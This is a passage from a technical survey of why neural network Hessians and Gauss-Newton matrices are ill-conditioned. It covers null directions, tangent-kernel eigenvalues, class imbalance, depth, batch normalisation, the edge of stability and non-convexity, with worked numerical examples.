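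- **Dead neurons.** If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every training example, small changes to its incoming or outgoing weights have no effect on the loss. All its weights are null directions of both G and H.
- **Duplicated neurons.** If two neurons have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Raising one outgoing weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing.

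These causes create very different numbers of null directions. In a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer and ten outputs, each hidden neuron has 794 weights (784 incoming and ten outgoing). Rescaling creates one null direction per hidden neuron, or about 0.13 per cent of the number of weights, whereas a dead neuron creates 794. An input that is always zero, such as a corner pixel in MNIST, creates one for every hidden neuron.

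A penalty on the weights breaks many of these symmetries and replaces their zero curvature with a small one. The curvature of 0.00042 in Grosse's autoencoder arose this way. Adding a weak penalty to a singular problem can therefore give a network a finite but very large condition number.

### Exact ranks for linear networks

To find out how many null directions a whole architecture has, Singh and colleagues study deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Let r be the number of dimensions that the inputs span, L the number of weight matrices, M the total number of hidden neurons, and q the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. If every weight matrix has full rank, as at a typical random initialisation, then under squared error

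rank G = q(r + K − q) and rank H = 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K).

The group proved the formula for G. For H, they proved an upper bound that is typically q² higher than the formula above, but the formula held exactly in their experiments.

Consider a linear network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, and ten outputs, and suppose the inputs span all 64 dimensions. It has 2,720 parameters. The formulas give rank 640 for G and 1,440 for H, so H has 1,280 null directions. G has rank 640 because a linear network, however many layers it has, only multiplies its input by a single matrix, which here is 10 × 64 and has 640 entries. With 200 training examples, the NK bound on the rank of G is 2,000, about three times the actual rank.

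The rank of H grows with the sum of the layer widths, but the number of parameters grows with the products of neighbouring widths. Doubling both hidden layers raises the number of parameters from 2,720 to 6,640 but the rank only from 1,440 to 2,440, so the share of flat directions rises from 47 to 63 per cent.

Singh and colleagues checked the formulas by computing complete Hessians in 64-bit arithmetic for randomly initialised networks, using shrunken images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predictions matched exactly for all three datasets, for squared error, cross-entropy and a third loss, and for several kinds of initialisation. (For cross-entropy, K − 1 replaces K.)

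In networks with activation functions, many of the zero eigenvalues become tiny but non-zero, so the exact rank is higher. The group therefore used the linear formula as a cut-off. For a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, they kept only as many of the top eigenvectors as the formula predicts and rebuilt H from those, with a relative error of 0.002 per cent. Results for other activation functions and losses were similar.

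That result is very useful for storing or approximating H, but less useful for inverting it. A small reconstruction error shows that the discarded eigenvalues are small compared with the largest ones, and Newton's method divides by those small values. Singh and colleagues consider them of little practical significance, but in the language model studied by Meterez and colleagues, most of the removable loss was in the directions with small eigenvalues. The rank experiments also used tiny networks, so the formula's accuracy as a cut-off in large models is unknown.

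### Nearly redundant parameters

Tiny eigenvalues arise when parameters are almost, but not quite, interchangeable. Each column of J lists the effects of one parameter on all the outputs. Suppose there are two training examples and two parameters. Raising the first parameter by one unit raises both outputs by 1, and raising the second raises the outputs by 1 and 0.9. Then

J = [1, 1; 1, 0.9],

and the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are about 3.81 and 0.0026, a ratio of 1,450. Both parameters do nearly the same thing, so changing one output without the other takes large and opposite changes to the two parameters.

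Researchers knew about this problem long before networks had millions of parameters. In *Ill-conditioning in neural network training problems*, Saarinen, Bramley and Cybenko (1993) concluded from analysis and experiments that feedforward networks commonly have ill-conditioned Hessians. They found that networks can have considerable redundancy among their parameters near a local minimum, whether or not the network fits the data well there. They also concluded that higher-order methods may be no more efficient than gradient descent on many of these problems.

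Newton's method can lose its fast convergence when H is singular, which is one reason for pessimism. O'Leary-Roseberry and Ghattas state that its convergence deteriorates from quadratic to linear. For example, the loss x⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, and each Newton step reduces x by only a third, so the number of correct digits grows steadily instead of doubling.

But x⁴ is flat only to second order, and the loss rises on either side of the minimum. The valley ab = 1 is flat along its whole length, which is a much easier case. Starting from a = b = 1.1, two Newton steps with G in place of H reduce the error ab − 1 from 0.21 to 0.0091 and then to 0.00002. The steps use the pseudoinverse, so they have no component along the null direction. Convergence is quadratic even though G is singular. Exact redundancy therefore does little harm to a method that ignores the null directions.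 Near-redundancy is worse because the small eigenvalues are nonzero and the method has to divide by them.

### The tangent kernel

The matrix that separates harmless flat directions from harmful ones is the tangent kernel. Stack the Jacobians of all N examples into one matrix with NK rows and p columns, and call it J from here on. For squared error, up to a constant factor,

G = JᵀJ/N and Θ = JJᵀ/N.

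G is p × p, while the tangent kernel Θ is NK × NK. Each entry of Θ is the dot product of two output gradients, divided by N. When an entry is large, changing the parameters to raise one output also changes the other a lot.

Θ and G have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If Θu = λu with λ not zero, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives G(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu), so λ is also an eigenvalue of G. The same argument works in the other direction. For other losses, it applies after weighting the rows of J by the square root of Q. The eigenvalues of the two matrices therefore differ only in the number of zeros. If p exceeds NK, G has at least p − NK zero eigenvalues, while Θ may have none.

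In the two-parameter example, add a third parameter that raises the first output by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Now

J = [1, 1, 1; 1, 0.9, −1],

and JJᵀ has eigenvalues 3.81 and 2.

| | Two parameters | Three parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of JᵀJ | 3.81, 0.0026 | 3.81, 2, 0 |
| Condition number of JᵀJ | 1,450 | infinite |
| Condition number of JJᵀ | 1,450 | 1.9 |

The extra parameter created a null direction, but it also made the training problem far easier because the network can now change the two outputs separately. More generally, if a new parameter leaves the existing gradients unchanged, it adds a positive semidefinite matrix to JJᵀ, which cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue. It may raise the largest eigenvalue, so the ratio of largest to smallest does not always improve.

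For gradient descent, the conditioning of Θ matters more than that of G. If the outputs are linear in the parameters, one step of size η turns the error vector e into (I − ηΘ)e, and the null directions of G do not appear in this formula. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a smaller condition number of the kernel led to faster training. Liu and colleagues base their PL* condition for convergence on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.

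### How small is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue?

If p is less than NK, the smallest eigenvalue of Θ is zero because J has too few columns. Small parameter changes then cannot correct some combinations of errors. It is harder to determine how far above zero the eigenvalue rises once there are enough parameters.

In *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020) proved that for randomly initialised deep ReLU networks with one output, a single layer of roughly N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, is enough to keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue away from zero. That layer can be anywhere in the network, and the others can be much narrower. In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) reduced the requirement to roughly N parameters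 between the last two hidden layers, for smooth activation functions. This is close to the minimum, because a network with far fewer than N parameters cannot fit N arbitrary targets. In their experiments with three-layer networks, the smallest eigenvalue grew in proportion to the square of the width.

The word "roughly" is needed because the condition in the second theorem includes the eighth power of log N, which is about 190 million for 50,000 examples. The theorem therefore establishes how the eigenvalue grows but does not give usable widths. Both papers also call a kernel well conditioned when its smallest eigenvalue is bounded below, which is weaker than having a small condition number because the largest eigenvalue may grow with N.

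If two training inputs are nearly identical, Θ is close to singular, however wide the network is. The two inputs have nearly identical output gradients, so Θ has two nearly identical rows. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) proved in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at most a constant times the distance between the two closest inputs, at any width. They define the kernel without the factor 1/N. The earlier theorems avoid the problem by assuming random data whose dimension grows with N.

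For N random points on a sphere in d dimensions, Karhadkar and colleagues find that the eigenvalue lies between N^(−4/(d−1)) and N^(−2/(d−1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. In three dimensions it falls at least as fast as 1/N, because the points soon become crowded. In 101 dimensions the upper bound falls only as N^(−0.02), so even a million points lower that bound only slightly.

In the linear network above, Θ has rank at most 640 however wide the hidden layers are, so it is singular with more than 64 training examples. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (2025) reports that greater depth can reduce the rank of J and so make gradient descent less efficient, even in a network wide enough to fit its data.

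### Does overparameterisation cause ill-conditioning?

Surplus parameters worsen the ordinary condition number almost by definition. When p is greater than NK, G is singular, and so is H at a perfect fit under squared error. Surplus parameters may instead improve the pseudo-condition number, which leaves out the zero eigenvalues, because theorems show that widening a non-linear network tends to raise the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, up to a limit set by the data.

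The pessimism of Saarinen and colleagues about higher-order methods also looks too general if the redundancy comes only from extra width. Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, study damped Newton steps on networks with one hidden layer. In the infinite-width limit, each eigenvalue λ of Θ, which sets the speed of gradient descent, gives way to

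λ/(γ + λ),

where γ is the rescaled damping. If γ is small compared with every λ, all these values are close to 1 and the network learns every component of the target at nearly the same speed. Without damping, a single step would reach zero loss, although G has infinitely many null directions.

They also tested a finite network with 1,000 neurons and 3,000 parameters on 128 samples of a wavy one-dimensional function. G has at least 2,872 null directions, yet damped Newton reduced the loss considerably faster than gradient descent or Adam, in both steps and computing time. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that surplus parameters alone make Newton's method fail, although the problem is very small and the theory requires the network to be wide enough for the damping to outweigh any negative curvature in the residual term.

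These results apply to practical networks only to the extent that the kernel describes them well. In very wide networks with standard scaling, each parameter barely moves and Θ stays almost constant throughout training. Real networks learn new internal features, which Karhadkar and colleagues acknowledge is hard to explain with this theory. The kernel's predictions also become independent of the data as infinitely wide networks grow deeper. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud and Carvalho (2025) dispute that large width and depth must lead to these failures. The bounds on the smallest eigenvalue hold at initialisation, but they can stop holding if the network's features change during training.

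In language models, NK is far larger than p, so Θ is singular, but comparing NK with p gives no reason to expect G to be singular too. Any exactly flat directions must come from symmetries, dead neurons or other redundancy in the architecture. Having too many parameters for the data therefore cannot explain the long tail of small eigenvalues that Meterez and colleagues measured.

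## Why are the remaining eigenvalues so unequal?

The nonzero eigenvalues of G and H span several orders of magnitude. Part of this spread comes from the data, because inputs are correlated and fall into classes, which can differ greatly in frequency. Part comes from the network, because signals pass through many layers and different kinds of layer have different curvature. Training also contributes, because the step size can determine how large the top eigenvalue becomes. Most studies isolate one cause in a small or simplified network, so the size of each effect in a large model is uncertain.

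### Correlated and uncentred inputs

Suppose a linear model multiplies an input x by a single weight matrix and is trained with squared error. The derivative of an output with respect to one of its weights is the input that the weight multiplies. Up to a constant, G is therefore block diagonal with one copy of Σ for each output, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples. This gives G the same condition number as Σ.

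Two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 give Σ the eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, a condition number of 199. Non-zero means can make the condition number even larger. If 784 independent inputs have variance 1 but also mean 1, then Σ has one eigenvalue of 785 and 783 eigenvalues of 1. Subtracting the means reduces the condition number from 785 to 1. Whitening, a linear transformation that turns Σ into the identity, removes both problems.

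In deep linear networks, Zhao and colleagues found that the condition number of G is almost proportional to that of the data. Whitening the CIFAR-10 images improved the conditioning of a linear network with 3,100 hidden units at initialisation. But whitening acts only on the first layer's inputs. Later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, which can again be correlated and have a nonzero mean. ReLU outputs, for instance, are never negative, so their mean is above zero.

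### Why there is about one outlier per class

When many gradients share a nonzero mean, that mean produces an outlier eigenvalue. Take 100 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, each the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and independent noise of length 1. In the average of their outer products, the shared vector produces one eigenvalue of about 1. The noise has the same total squared length, but it is spread over about 100 directions, so each gets an eigenvalue of about 0.01.

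For cross-entropy, G is a weighted average of this kind. Each training example contributes one gradient for every possible label, the gradient it would have if that label were correct, weighted by the probability the network gives that label. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, sorts these gradients by the example's true class and by the hypothetical label. Examples of the same class have similar gradients, so K classes give K class means and about K outliers. Within a class, the means for different wrong labels also differ, which adds up to K(K − 1) further eigenvalues. The remaining variation between individual examples produces the bulk of G.

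Papyan tested this account by removing one component of G at a time and recomputing the spectrum. The network was VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, trained on 136 CIFAR-10 images per class. Removing the class means eliminated the ten outliers, removing the differences between wrong labels eliminated a second small group, and removing the variation between examples eliminated the bulk. The second group lay below the bulk in this network, although Papyan's general scheme places it above. Papyan had already predicted the outliers' sizes by averaging derivatives, without computing any eigenvalues, in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019).

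Class structure explains the top of H's spectrum but not the rest. Papyan split the H of a VGG11 trained on MNIST into G and a residual term, and found that the outliers came from G while the bulk came largely from the residual term. All these experiments used the same number of examples in every class.

### Rare classes and rare words

Language is far less balanced. A common approximation, Zipf's law, puts the frequency of the k-th most common word in proportion to 1/k. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a loss that has one parameter wₖ per class and weights each class by its frequency πₖ:

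π₁w₁²/2 + π₂w₂²/2 + … 

The Hessian is diagonal, with the frequencies as its eigenvalues. For 50,000 tokens that follow Zipf's law, the condition number is 50,000. With step size 1/π₁, gradient descent fits the most common token in one step, but it multiplies the error for the k-th most common token by 1 − 1/k per step, so halving the error for the thousandth takes about 690 steps. The rare tokens also matter for the total loss, because the 49,800 or so tokens outside the most common 170 make up half the text.

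A real classifier starts out better conditioned than this. In a linear classifier with cross-entropy, the block of H for class k's weights is the average of q(1 − q)xxᵀ, where q is the probability the model gives to class k. If all weights start at zero, every class has the same q and every block is the same. Once the model gives a substantial probability q to the correct class, the block for class k becomes approximately

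q(1 − q) πₖ Σₖ,

where Σₖ is the average of xxᵀ over that class's examples. Successful learning therefore makes the blocks as unequal as the class frequencies. The derivation assumes a very large number of classes and covers only those more frequent than average, but Kunstner and colleagues saw the pattern in experiments with more than about 1,000 classes.

They also created the problem artificially in image networks. They added about 10,000 classes of five images each to the ten MNIST classes, which have about 5,000 images each, by copying images and drawing a barcode in the corner. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. A ResNet-18 on an ImageNet subset showed a similar gap when the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k, but not when all classes were equally frequent. However, if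 the inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another, the model learns each example independently, and gradient descent fits rare classes as quickly as common ones despite the imbalance.

Class frequencies probably help to spread out the 8,000 or so head eigenvalues of the language model that Meterez and colleagues measured, since those eigenvectors lie mostly in the final layer. The mechanism above acts only on that layer, so it can't fully explain the tail, whose eigenvectors involve every type of layer. This is true even though G's eigenvalues in the tail fall off with an exponent of 0.96, close to that of Zipf's law. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that features inside a network may also have very unequal frequencies and affect the middle layers in a similar way, but they don't test this.

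### How layers multiply

The gradient for a layer's weights combines the signal that reaches the layer from below with the effect of its output on the layers above. In a linear network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, these depend on two products: Bₗ, the product of all the matrices below layer l, and Aₗ, the product of all those above it. For squared error and hidden layers wider than both input and output, Zhao and colleagues prove that the pseudo-condition number of G is at most

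κ(Σ) · [γ₁ κ(A₁)² κ(B₁)² + … + γ_L κ(A_L)² κ(B_L)²].

The weights γₗ add up to 1, and each is proportional to the product of the squared smallest singular values of Aₗ and Bₗ.

Products of matrices can be much worse conditioned than their factors. Suppose the data are white and L identical layers each leave one coordinate unchanged and multiply a second by s. The eigenvalues of G are then

L, 1 + s² + … + s^(2(L−1)) (twice), and L·s^(2(L−1)).

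With s = 1/2 and ten layers, the largest of the remaining eigenvalues is 10 and the smallest is about 0.00004. Their ratio is 4⁹, or about 260,000, even though each layer alone has a condition number of only 2.

Randomly initialised layers worsen the conditioning much less, because they don't all shrink the same direction. For linear networks of fixed width on whitened MNIST, Zhao and colleagues found that the condition number grew roughly quadratically with depth. The condition numbers of the individual products grew exponentially, but mainly because their smallest singular values shrank, which also reduces their weights γₗ. A bound that uses the largest term instead of the weighted average is far too loose to be useful.

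Greater width improves the conditioning of these networks. A random m × d matrix has singular values between roughly √m − √d and √m + √d, up to a common scale. With 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, the matrix's squared condition number is about 225, but with 3,136 hidden units it is only 9. In a network with one very wide hidden layer, the bound therefore depends mainly on the condition number of the data. When Zhao and colleagues increased width in proportion to depth, the condition number grew more slowly with depth, and it fell when the ratio of width to depth was large enough. Pruning the smallest weights of a ResNet-20 or a small vision transformer before training raised the condition number and slowed training.

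Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, turn a weight matrix W into W + βI. If this raises every singular value by β, then with β = 1 the condition number of a layer whose singular values range from 0.1 to 1 falls from 10 to about 1.8. The assumption holds only for special matrices. When W = −I, for example, a skip connection with β = 1 makes the weight matrix zero. But measured condition numbers also improved with skip connections, on whitened MNIST and CIFAR-10 at random initialisation. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing skip connections moved all of ResNet-32's eigenvalues towards zero, which is compatible with this result because eigenvalues can shrink together without becoming more equal.

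The results for width do not reliably hold for non-linear networks. Using 500 whitened MNIST images, Zhao and colleagues found that the condition number increased with width in networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. With ordinary ReLU units and 1,000 images, wider networks had lower condition numbers and trained faster. The two experiments also differ in other ways. In a small ReLU network, the pseudo-condition number became very sensitive to the cut-off after training. Neither result can be assumed to hold for deeper networks.

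The linear theory also predicts much less spread than real spectra have. A three-layer linear network of width 500, trained on whitened CIFAR-10 images for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data), had a pseudo-condition number between 6 and 12 throughout training. There is hardly any ill-conditioning when the inputs are white, the layers are wide and there are no activation functions.

### Depth with perfectly balanced data

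A smaller effect of depth remains even when the layers distort nothing. With s = 0 in the example above, each layer passes on one direction perfectly and blocks the other, and the eigenvalues are L, 1, 1 and 0. Changes to any of the L layers can alter how strongly the surviving input direction affects the surviving output direction, and their contributions to the curvature add up. Only a change to the last layer can send the surviving signal to a new output direction, and only a change to the first can let in a new input direction, so each of these changes has a curvature of 1.

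Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Depth, Not Data*. They train a deep linear network with L layers on white inputs to reproduce a map with r equal non-zero singular values, starting from weights already aligned with that map. If the layers' singular values stay close together, the non-zero eigenvalues of H settle into two groups, and the ratio between the groups is of order L. If the singular values are all equal, the ratio is exactly L in the limit. In a simulation with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, r = 4 and three layers, H had 16 large eigenvalues and 72 smaller ones, and the ratio between the two groups was about 3. The ratio also followed L for depths from 2 to 7 when they added tanh activations.

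This shows that eigenvalues can form two separate groups without unequal data. But the effect is small compared with the observed spread, since even 100 layers give a factor of only 100. The theorem also gives too many large eigenvalues. It gives r², which would be 100 for ten equally important output directions, whereas classifiers have about ten outliers.

When the target's singular values are unequal, adding layers makes the Hessian's eigenvalues more unequal, up to a limit. Suppose the network has to reproduce a map with singular values 1 and 0.1, and all L layers have the same singular values. Then each layer's smaller singular value s is the L-th root of 0.1, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is 10^(2(L−1)/L). This is 1 for a single layer, 10 for two layers, and close to 100 for many. As long as the layers stay balanced in this way, the eigenvalue ratio can't exceed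 the square of the ratio between the target's singular values.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each internal signal to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the current mini-batch, the small set of examples used for one training step. To see how it affects the outliers, Ghorbani and colleagues removed it from networks that had it and added it to networks that did not. They measured the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the K-th largest, and in ResNet-32 this ratio was consistently much higher without batch normalisation. Similarly, the outliers in VGG on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet were far from the bulk only without batch normalisation. So although class structure can explain the number of outliers, their size depends heavily on the architecture.

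The outliers slow training by forcing a small step size and by dominating the gradient. In ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, almost all of the gradient's squared length lay in the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors of H, and the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the path towards the final parameters. Both problems were much milder with batch normalisation.

A follow-up experiment strengthens the link. Ghorbani and colleagues trained ResNet-32 with means and variances computed from the whole dataset instead of each mini-batch, a change already known to make training slow and unstable. The outliers returned and training slowed. The largest eigenvalue was about the same size as in the normal network, but it was larger relative to the other eigenvalues.

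It is less clear why batch normalisation suppresses the outliers. It centres the inputs to each layer, which should help, and Zhao and colleagues found that it clearly improved the conditioning of a linear network with one hidden layer on unwhitened images. But normalising with statistics from the whole dataset also centres the signals, and the outliers remained, so centring cannot be the whole explanation for ResNet-32.

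### Different kinds of layer in a transformer

A transformer combines parameter blocks with very different functions, such as attention matrices and feed-forward matrices. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Hessian spectrum varies dramatically from block to block, which it calls block heterogeneity. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) compares the blocks' spectra at initialisation using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The distances were significantly smaller in convolutional image networks than in transformers.

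Differences in eigenvalue scale between blocks can make the whole Hessian ill-conditioned even when each block is well-conditioned. If one block has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and another has 0.002 and 0.001, each has a condition number of 2, but together they have a condition number of 2,000. A step size small enough for the first block is far too small for the second, so giving each block its own step size removes nearly all of the difficulty. For quadratic losses with this block structure, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* proves that the number of steps Adam needs grows with the largest condition number of any one block, while the number gradient descent needs grows with the condition number of the whole Hessian.

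Zhang and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on mini-batches) matched Adam on problems without block heterogeneity but fell behind on problems with it. This gap could instead be due to rare classes. Kunstner and colleagues found little difference between the two optimisers for a vision transformer on ordinary ImageNet, but a clear one after they made the classes unequal. This is evidence that the transformer architecture alone does not cause the gap. But block heterogeneity exists at initialisation, before the imbalance that Kunstner and colleagues describe develops, so the two causes are probably distinct and their effects may add up.

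Differences between blocks are also unlikely to explain the long tail of the language-model spectrum, because the tail's eigenvectors do not concentrate in a few unusually flat blocks.

### How the step size affects the largest eigenvalue

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges if any eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. In neural networks, the curvature tends to adapt to the step size. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) summarises experiments, including those of Cohen and colleagues in 2021, in which the largest eigenvalue dipped briefly and then kept rising, a pattern called progressive sharpening. Under full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size, the eigenvalue often stopped rising near 2/η and hovered there as training continued, a regime called the edge of stability. According to *The Road Taken* (2026), the eigenvalue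 can also fall rapidly towards 2/η at the start, depending on the initialisation.

The value 2/η follows from the way the parameters bounce across a valley. When they return to almost the same place every second step, each step reverses the previous one, so the gradients at its two ends are nearly equal and opposite. If g is the gradient at the start, the step is d = −ηg and the gradient changes by about −2g, which is (2/η)d. This change also equals the average Hessian along the step multiplied by d, so the average Hessian has a curvature of about 2/η in the direction of the step. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) develops this argument and shows that the Hessian at some point on the step has the same curvature in that direction.

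The bouncing also stops the curvature from rising much further, an effect called self-stabilisation. The earlier two-parameter loss (ab − 1)²/2 shows how. The non-zero eigenvalue along its valley of minima, a² + b², is smallest where a and b are equal. If e is the current error ab − 1, one step of gradient descent changes the imbalance between the parameters to

(a² − b²)(1 − η²e²).

While the error is nonzero, each moderate step makes a and b more equal in size, which moves the parameters towards a flatter part of the valley. With η = 0.5, the threshold is 4. If training starts from a = 2 and b = 0.51, near a minimum with curvature 4.25, the error changes sign at every step and grows to about 0.2. Meanwhile, the parameters drift along the valley, and the error dies out near a minimum with curvature of about 3.75. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives the same opposing effect for general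 losses. The effect appears as a term in the equation for the largest eigenvalue, and this term depends on the size of the oscillations.

The two-parameter example has no progressive sharpening, the cause of which is less well understood. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that influential earlier papers assumed sharpening without specifying a mechanism.

At the edge of stability, halving the step size roughly doubles the largest eigenvalue. If the tail eigenvalues don't change, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to them also roughly doubles, even though the network and data are the same. The threshold depends on the optimiser. For Adam with its usual momentum setting of 0.9, *Taming Curvature* (2026) gives a limit of about 38/η for the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian P⁻¹H. It also reports that previous work had verified the theory only on models of up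 to about 25 million parameters.

The rule is also less reliable for mini-batches, because each step follows a different loss with its own Hessian, and stability depends on how these Hessians vary. Lowering the step size does not always make the Hessian sharper either. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the large eigenvalues of ResNet-32's Hessian shrank considerably after a scheduled drop in the step size and stayed smaller for the rest of training.

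## What does non-convexity add, and how does it mislead Newton's method?

Non-convexity affects the sign of the Hessian's eigenvalues, while correlated inputs, depth and rare classes affect their size. A negative eigenvalue makes H indefinite but not necessarily ill-conditioned, as the saddle of (ab − 1)²/2 showed. Newton's method moves uphill along directions of negative curvature. It can also take very large steps when the parameters are near a point where an eigenvalue changes sign, because that eigenvalue is close to zero and H therefore has a very large inverse.

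### Eigenvalues that pass through zero

Away from its minima, the loss (ab − 1)²/2 has the Hessian

H = [b², 2ab − 1; 2ab − 1, a²].

When a = b, the Hessian has eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3ab − 1 and eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 1 − ab. Moving along the first changes the product ab, while moving along the second leaves it unchanged to first order.

| ab, with a = b | Eigenvalue along (1, 1) | Eigenvalue along (1, −1) | Condition number |
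|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | infinite |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 197 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | infinite |
| 1.01 | 2.03 | −0.01 | 203 |

The Hessian barely changes between ab = 0.99 and ab = 1.01, but the eigenvalue of its inverse along (1, −1) goes from 100 to −100. The exact gradient has no component in this direction when a = b, so the exact Newton step is unaffected. But if a mini-batch gradient has an error of 0.001 in this direction, the Newton step has an error of 0.1, which points in opposite directions on the two sides of the valley.

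If the Hessian H varies continuously with the parameters, an eigenvalue can change sign only by passing through zero, where H has no inverse. In a ReLU network, H can jump when a neuron switches on or off, so an eigenvalue can change sign without passing through zero. A change of size δ in H moves each eigenvalue by at most δ, so only eigenvalues within δ of zero can change sign. Nearly all the eigenvalues of a large network's Hessian are close to zero, so the signs of many may depend on which examples are in the batch.

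### Why saddle points attract Newton's method

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, compare gradient descent and Newton's method near a saddle. Let cᵢ be the displacement from the saddle along eigenvector vᵢ. The gradient's component in that direction is λᵢcᵢ, so gradient descent changes cᵢ by −ηλᵢcᵢ. This correctly moves toward the saddle along vᵢ if λᵢ is positive and away from it if λᵢ is negative, though slowly if |λᵢ| is small. Newton's method divides the gradient component by λᵢ, so it changes cᵢ by −cᵢ whatever the sign of λᵢ and goes straight to the saddle.

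This is why the Newton step from a = b = 0.1 landed at about −0.002 in the two-parameter example. On the line a = b, each step replaces a by

2a³/(3a² − 1),

so the second step lands within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the saddle. Every start on this line with a between 0 and about 0.447 converges to the saddle in the same way. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 instead moves from 0.1 to 0.15 and then to 0.22, and after eight steps it is within 0.002 of the minimum at a = b = 1.

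An eigenvalue crosses zero at a = b ≈ 0.577, and the formula gives very different Newton steps from nearby points on either side. The step from 0.6 lands at 5.4, and the step from 0.55 lands at −3.6. Both runs later converge, but to different minima.

### Non-convexity next to the minima

Negative curvature disappears close to a minimum if the minimum is isolated and H is positive definite there, since H then stays positive definite nearby. Liu and colleagues show that negative curvature generally remains near the minima of overparameterised networks, because these minima form a curved surface.

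Their argument uses the fact that if a function is convex in some ball, the straight line between any two of its minima in that ball also consists of minima. The points (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909) both satisfy ab = 1, but their midpoint has a product of about 1.0023 and so a loss above zero. The midpoint of any two distinct points on this curve also has a loss above zero, however close together they are, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of any minimum.

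The Hessian leads to the same conclusion. For one training example and one output, H = G + rK, where r is the output minus its target and K is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. At a minimum r is zero, but nearby it takes both signs. G has rank 1, so it can add positive curvature in only one direction. If K has rank 2 or more, H must therefore have a negative eigenvalue on at least one side of the valley. In the example this is the side where ab exceeds 1. For n constraints, Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is non-convex near a perfect fit if the first derivatives do not vanish there and at least one output's K has rank above 2n.

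The argument from curved minima holds even when a model does not have more parameters than constraints, because symmetries such as the one between a and b give language models curved families of equivalent parameter settings. If one of those settings is a minimum, the loss is non-convex around it too.

### Why gradient descent can converge anyway

In place of convexity, Liu and colleagues use a condition they call PL*, a variant of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. It requires that, for some μ > 0 and every point in a region,

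½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL.

The gradient can then be small only if the loss is small, so the region contains no saddles or poor local minima. For squared error with error vector e and tangent kernel Θ, the left-hand side is eᵀΘe/(2N) and the loss is ‖e‖²/(2N), so the condition holds with μ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of Θ.

Suppose no curvature in the region exceeds β, and let the step size be 1/β. A gradient step then reduces the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), which by PL* is at least μL/β. Each step multiplies the loss by at most

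1 − μ/β.

This calculation uses only an upper limit on the curvature, not the smallest eigenvalue of H, on which the condition number depends. Negative curvature along the step does no harm, because it makes the loss fall further than calculated.

For the two-parameter loss, ½‖∇L‖² equals (a² + b²)L, so PL* holds with μ = 1 everywhere outside a circle of radius 1 around the saddle. That region includes the whole valley of minima and the non-convex area beside it. The condition fails at the saddle, and progress is slow near it.

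The condition must hold throughout a ball around the starting point, with a radius proportional to the initial error divided by μ. Liu and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy this, but the required width is very large and, for three hidden layers, includes a factor of (1/μ)^20. If there are more constraints than parameters, Θ is singular and PL* cannot hold for every set of targets. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a weaker version that applies only while the loss is above a threshold.

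None of this protects Newton's method, because PL* concerns the length of the gradient, and Newton's method divides the gradient by eigenvalues of H that may be tiny or negative.

A different explanation for the success of gradient descent is that it seldom moves along directions of negative curvature. Littwin and Wolf (2020), in *On the Convex Behavior of Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 image networks of five widths and estimated the curvature along the gradient from the change in loss at each step. The curvature was positive for most of training and generally larger in wider networks. They also prove that in randomly initialised linear networks, the residual term's curvature along the gradient is zero on average. So H can have many negative eigenvalues even when the loss looks nearly convex along the path of gradient descent.

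### When negative eigenvalues appear and shrink

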